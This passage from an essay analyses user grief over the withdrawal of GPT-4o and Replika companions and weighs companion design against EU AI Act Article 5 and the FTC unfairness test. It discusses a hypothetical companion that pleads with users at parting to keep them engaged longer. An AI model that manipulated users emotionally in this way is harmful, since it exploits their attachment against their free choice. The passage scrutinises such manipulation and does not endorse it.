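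*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English-language posts from the first protest. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and 13% described relying on it for work or other practical purposes. One user wrote of a companion called Rui, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." Another said GPT-4o had saved them from anxiety and depression. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025), which compares Japanese and English comments, quotes a Japanese user who "cried all morning".

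Many users objected both to the loss and to how OpenAI had made the decision. One compared the company to a "tyrant parent" who takes away a child's plate and claims to know better what the child wants. Lai found demands about rights or choice in 52% of posts that used words like "forced", compared with 15% of posts with little or no such language. But only 31 posts used such words, and all 1,482 posts in the sample came from 381 accounts.

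*The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) analyzes 61,846 posts from 6,270 accounts about both withdrawals of GPT-4o. It used GPT-4o mini, a smaller relative of that model, to code the posts. Among the 22,879 posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37% cited trust or the continuity of a relationship, 31% the model's style or quality, 29% users' rights and 28% the lack of an equivalent. A post could be counted under two reasons. Many protesters argued about fairness and what the replacement could do, so their approval of GPT-4o was more than a craving for comfort.

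Neither Lai nor Wu measured anyone's health before and after. The protesters were also a small minority. OpenAI (2026) said only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day, though given ChatGPT's size, that could be several hundred thousand people.

In the same announcement, OpenAI promised a version of ChatGPT based on "treating adults like adults", a principle it had not always applied to GPT-4o. Wu notes that from September 2025 the company could switch sensitive or emotional conversations to another model even if the user had chosen GPT-4o. OpenAI may have had good reason to do this, since GPT-4o had sometimes missed signs of delusion. But a switch that applies to everyone also overrides the choice of the woman who has no delusions.

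### What grief is evidence of

Grief shows that people valued what they lost, but not that it was good for them. People grieve for abusive partners, and some for cigarettes. Whether users of Replika and GPT-4o lost something good depends on what the companion did for them while they had it. A person who slept better and argued less during her year with GPT-4o probably lost something good for her. But if she had stopped seeing her friends, losing the companion may have hurt badly and still left her better off a year later.

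Grief is better evidence of vulnerability. A single company could change or remove the companion overnight, and users such as Rui's owner didn't think they could move their companions elsewhere. Lai calls this "platform-bound companionship". Republican political philosophers such as Philip Pettit would object even if the company never used its power, because they think a person who lives at someone else's discretion is less free. The company could also use the attachment to raise prices.

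The benefits of dependence often come with vulnerability, as they do in a marriage. A company has less excuse for the vulnerability, because it can reduce the risk without making the companion less pleasant. It could give long notice of changes or shutdowns, let users export their companion's memory and personality, or keep old versions available for a while. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026), a study of five online communities, says that no major platform had designed a deliberate ending, and recommends explicit closure that directs users towards other people.

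Other people's reactions can make the loss harder. *Emotional Dependency and Parasocial Grief*, a systematic review, links the loss to disenfranchised grief, which is grief that others don't recognise as legitimate. Some users try to restore the old personality by getting around the software's restrictions, while others hold rituals online. Researchers should avoid treating grief itself as an illness. *Disrupted Companionship* (2026), a study of several platforms, measures grief separately from depression, anxiety and suicidal expression.

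The Italian order was meant to protect people, but Luka's response to it upset many adults who had wanted the feature. A regulator that objects to a companion's design could therefore require gradual changes and warnings, unless the danger is urgent.

### Consent under Article 5

Consent matters "in certain cases", according to paragraph 130 of the European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*. The Commission gives the example of a system that teaches a language through subliminal techniques, which isn't manipulative if it operates transparently and users make a free and informed choice to use it. A companion maker could argue by analogy that a user who knows why the companion acts sad at parting, and chooses that setting anyway, is not being manipulated.

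Users' consent has to cover the technique as well as the product. The Commission says that people who are unaware of the techniques "or their impact" don't choose freely, and few users could know the impact on their first day. A company would have a stronger case if it explained the technique at the start and asked for consent again after a month or two, when users had experienced some of its effects.

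A user's consent can help a company show that its technique wasn't manipulative or that her decision was informed. It helps less if she later finds that she can't stop, because Article 5 also covers techniques that people recognise but can't resist. The Commission doesn't say that a person can consent to significant harm. Even for subliminal techniques in psychological treatment, it requires medical standards as well as explicit consent.

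Paragraph 84 covers addiction-like behaviour whose harm has yet to appear, so a company cannot use a user's satisfaction today to rebut evidence that people like her tend to lose control later. But the paragraph concerns behaviour that undermines free choice, so it does not cover a user who could stop and doesn't want to. If an authority counted her as a victim in order to protect her autonomy, it would be ignoring her own decision.

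### Approval as a benefit in the US test

The FTC has to weigh a practice's benefits to consumers, and users' approval is obvious evidence of them. If the woman pays for the companion, understands it and enjoys it, the FTC would have little reason to deny that she benefits. The 1980 policy statement ordinarily doesn't count emotional effects as injury, but it doesn't require benefits to be tangible. A company could therefore cite users' enjoyment as a benefit even though the FTC would have difficulty counting their distress as an injury.

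The weight of that approval should depend on how the company obtained it. Approval from users who knew about the tuning, or who came back after a break, would be good evidence of a benefit. A five-star rating that the companion requested during an affectionate conversation would be very weak evidence. Approval also doesn't erase a serious injury to someone else, so the woman's contentment would have to be weighed against the 500 extra illnesses in the invented app.

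Dependence could also matter in a case about the withdrawal of a service or feature. AI-DICE suggests that distress after a sudden loss of service may be a consumer-protection issue. The FTC would find financial loss easier to address than distress. De Freitas and colleagues report that Replika sold lifetime subscriptions for $299.99. A customer who bought one for a feature that the company later removed would have a complaint similar to those of Orkin's customers.

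In the hypothetical app, most users are glad of the extra 15 minutes, but nobody has asked them about the pleas. The maker could give them a month with a companion that says goodnight without pleading, then let them choose. If most of them turned the pleas back on, the maker could fairly call the pleas a benefit. If they didn't, the maker could no longer defend the pleas by citing users' approval of the companion.
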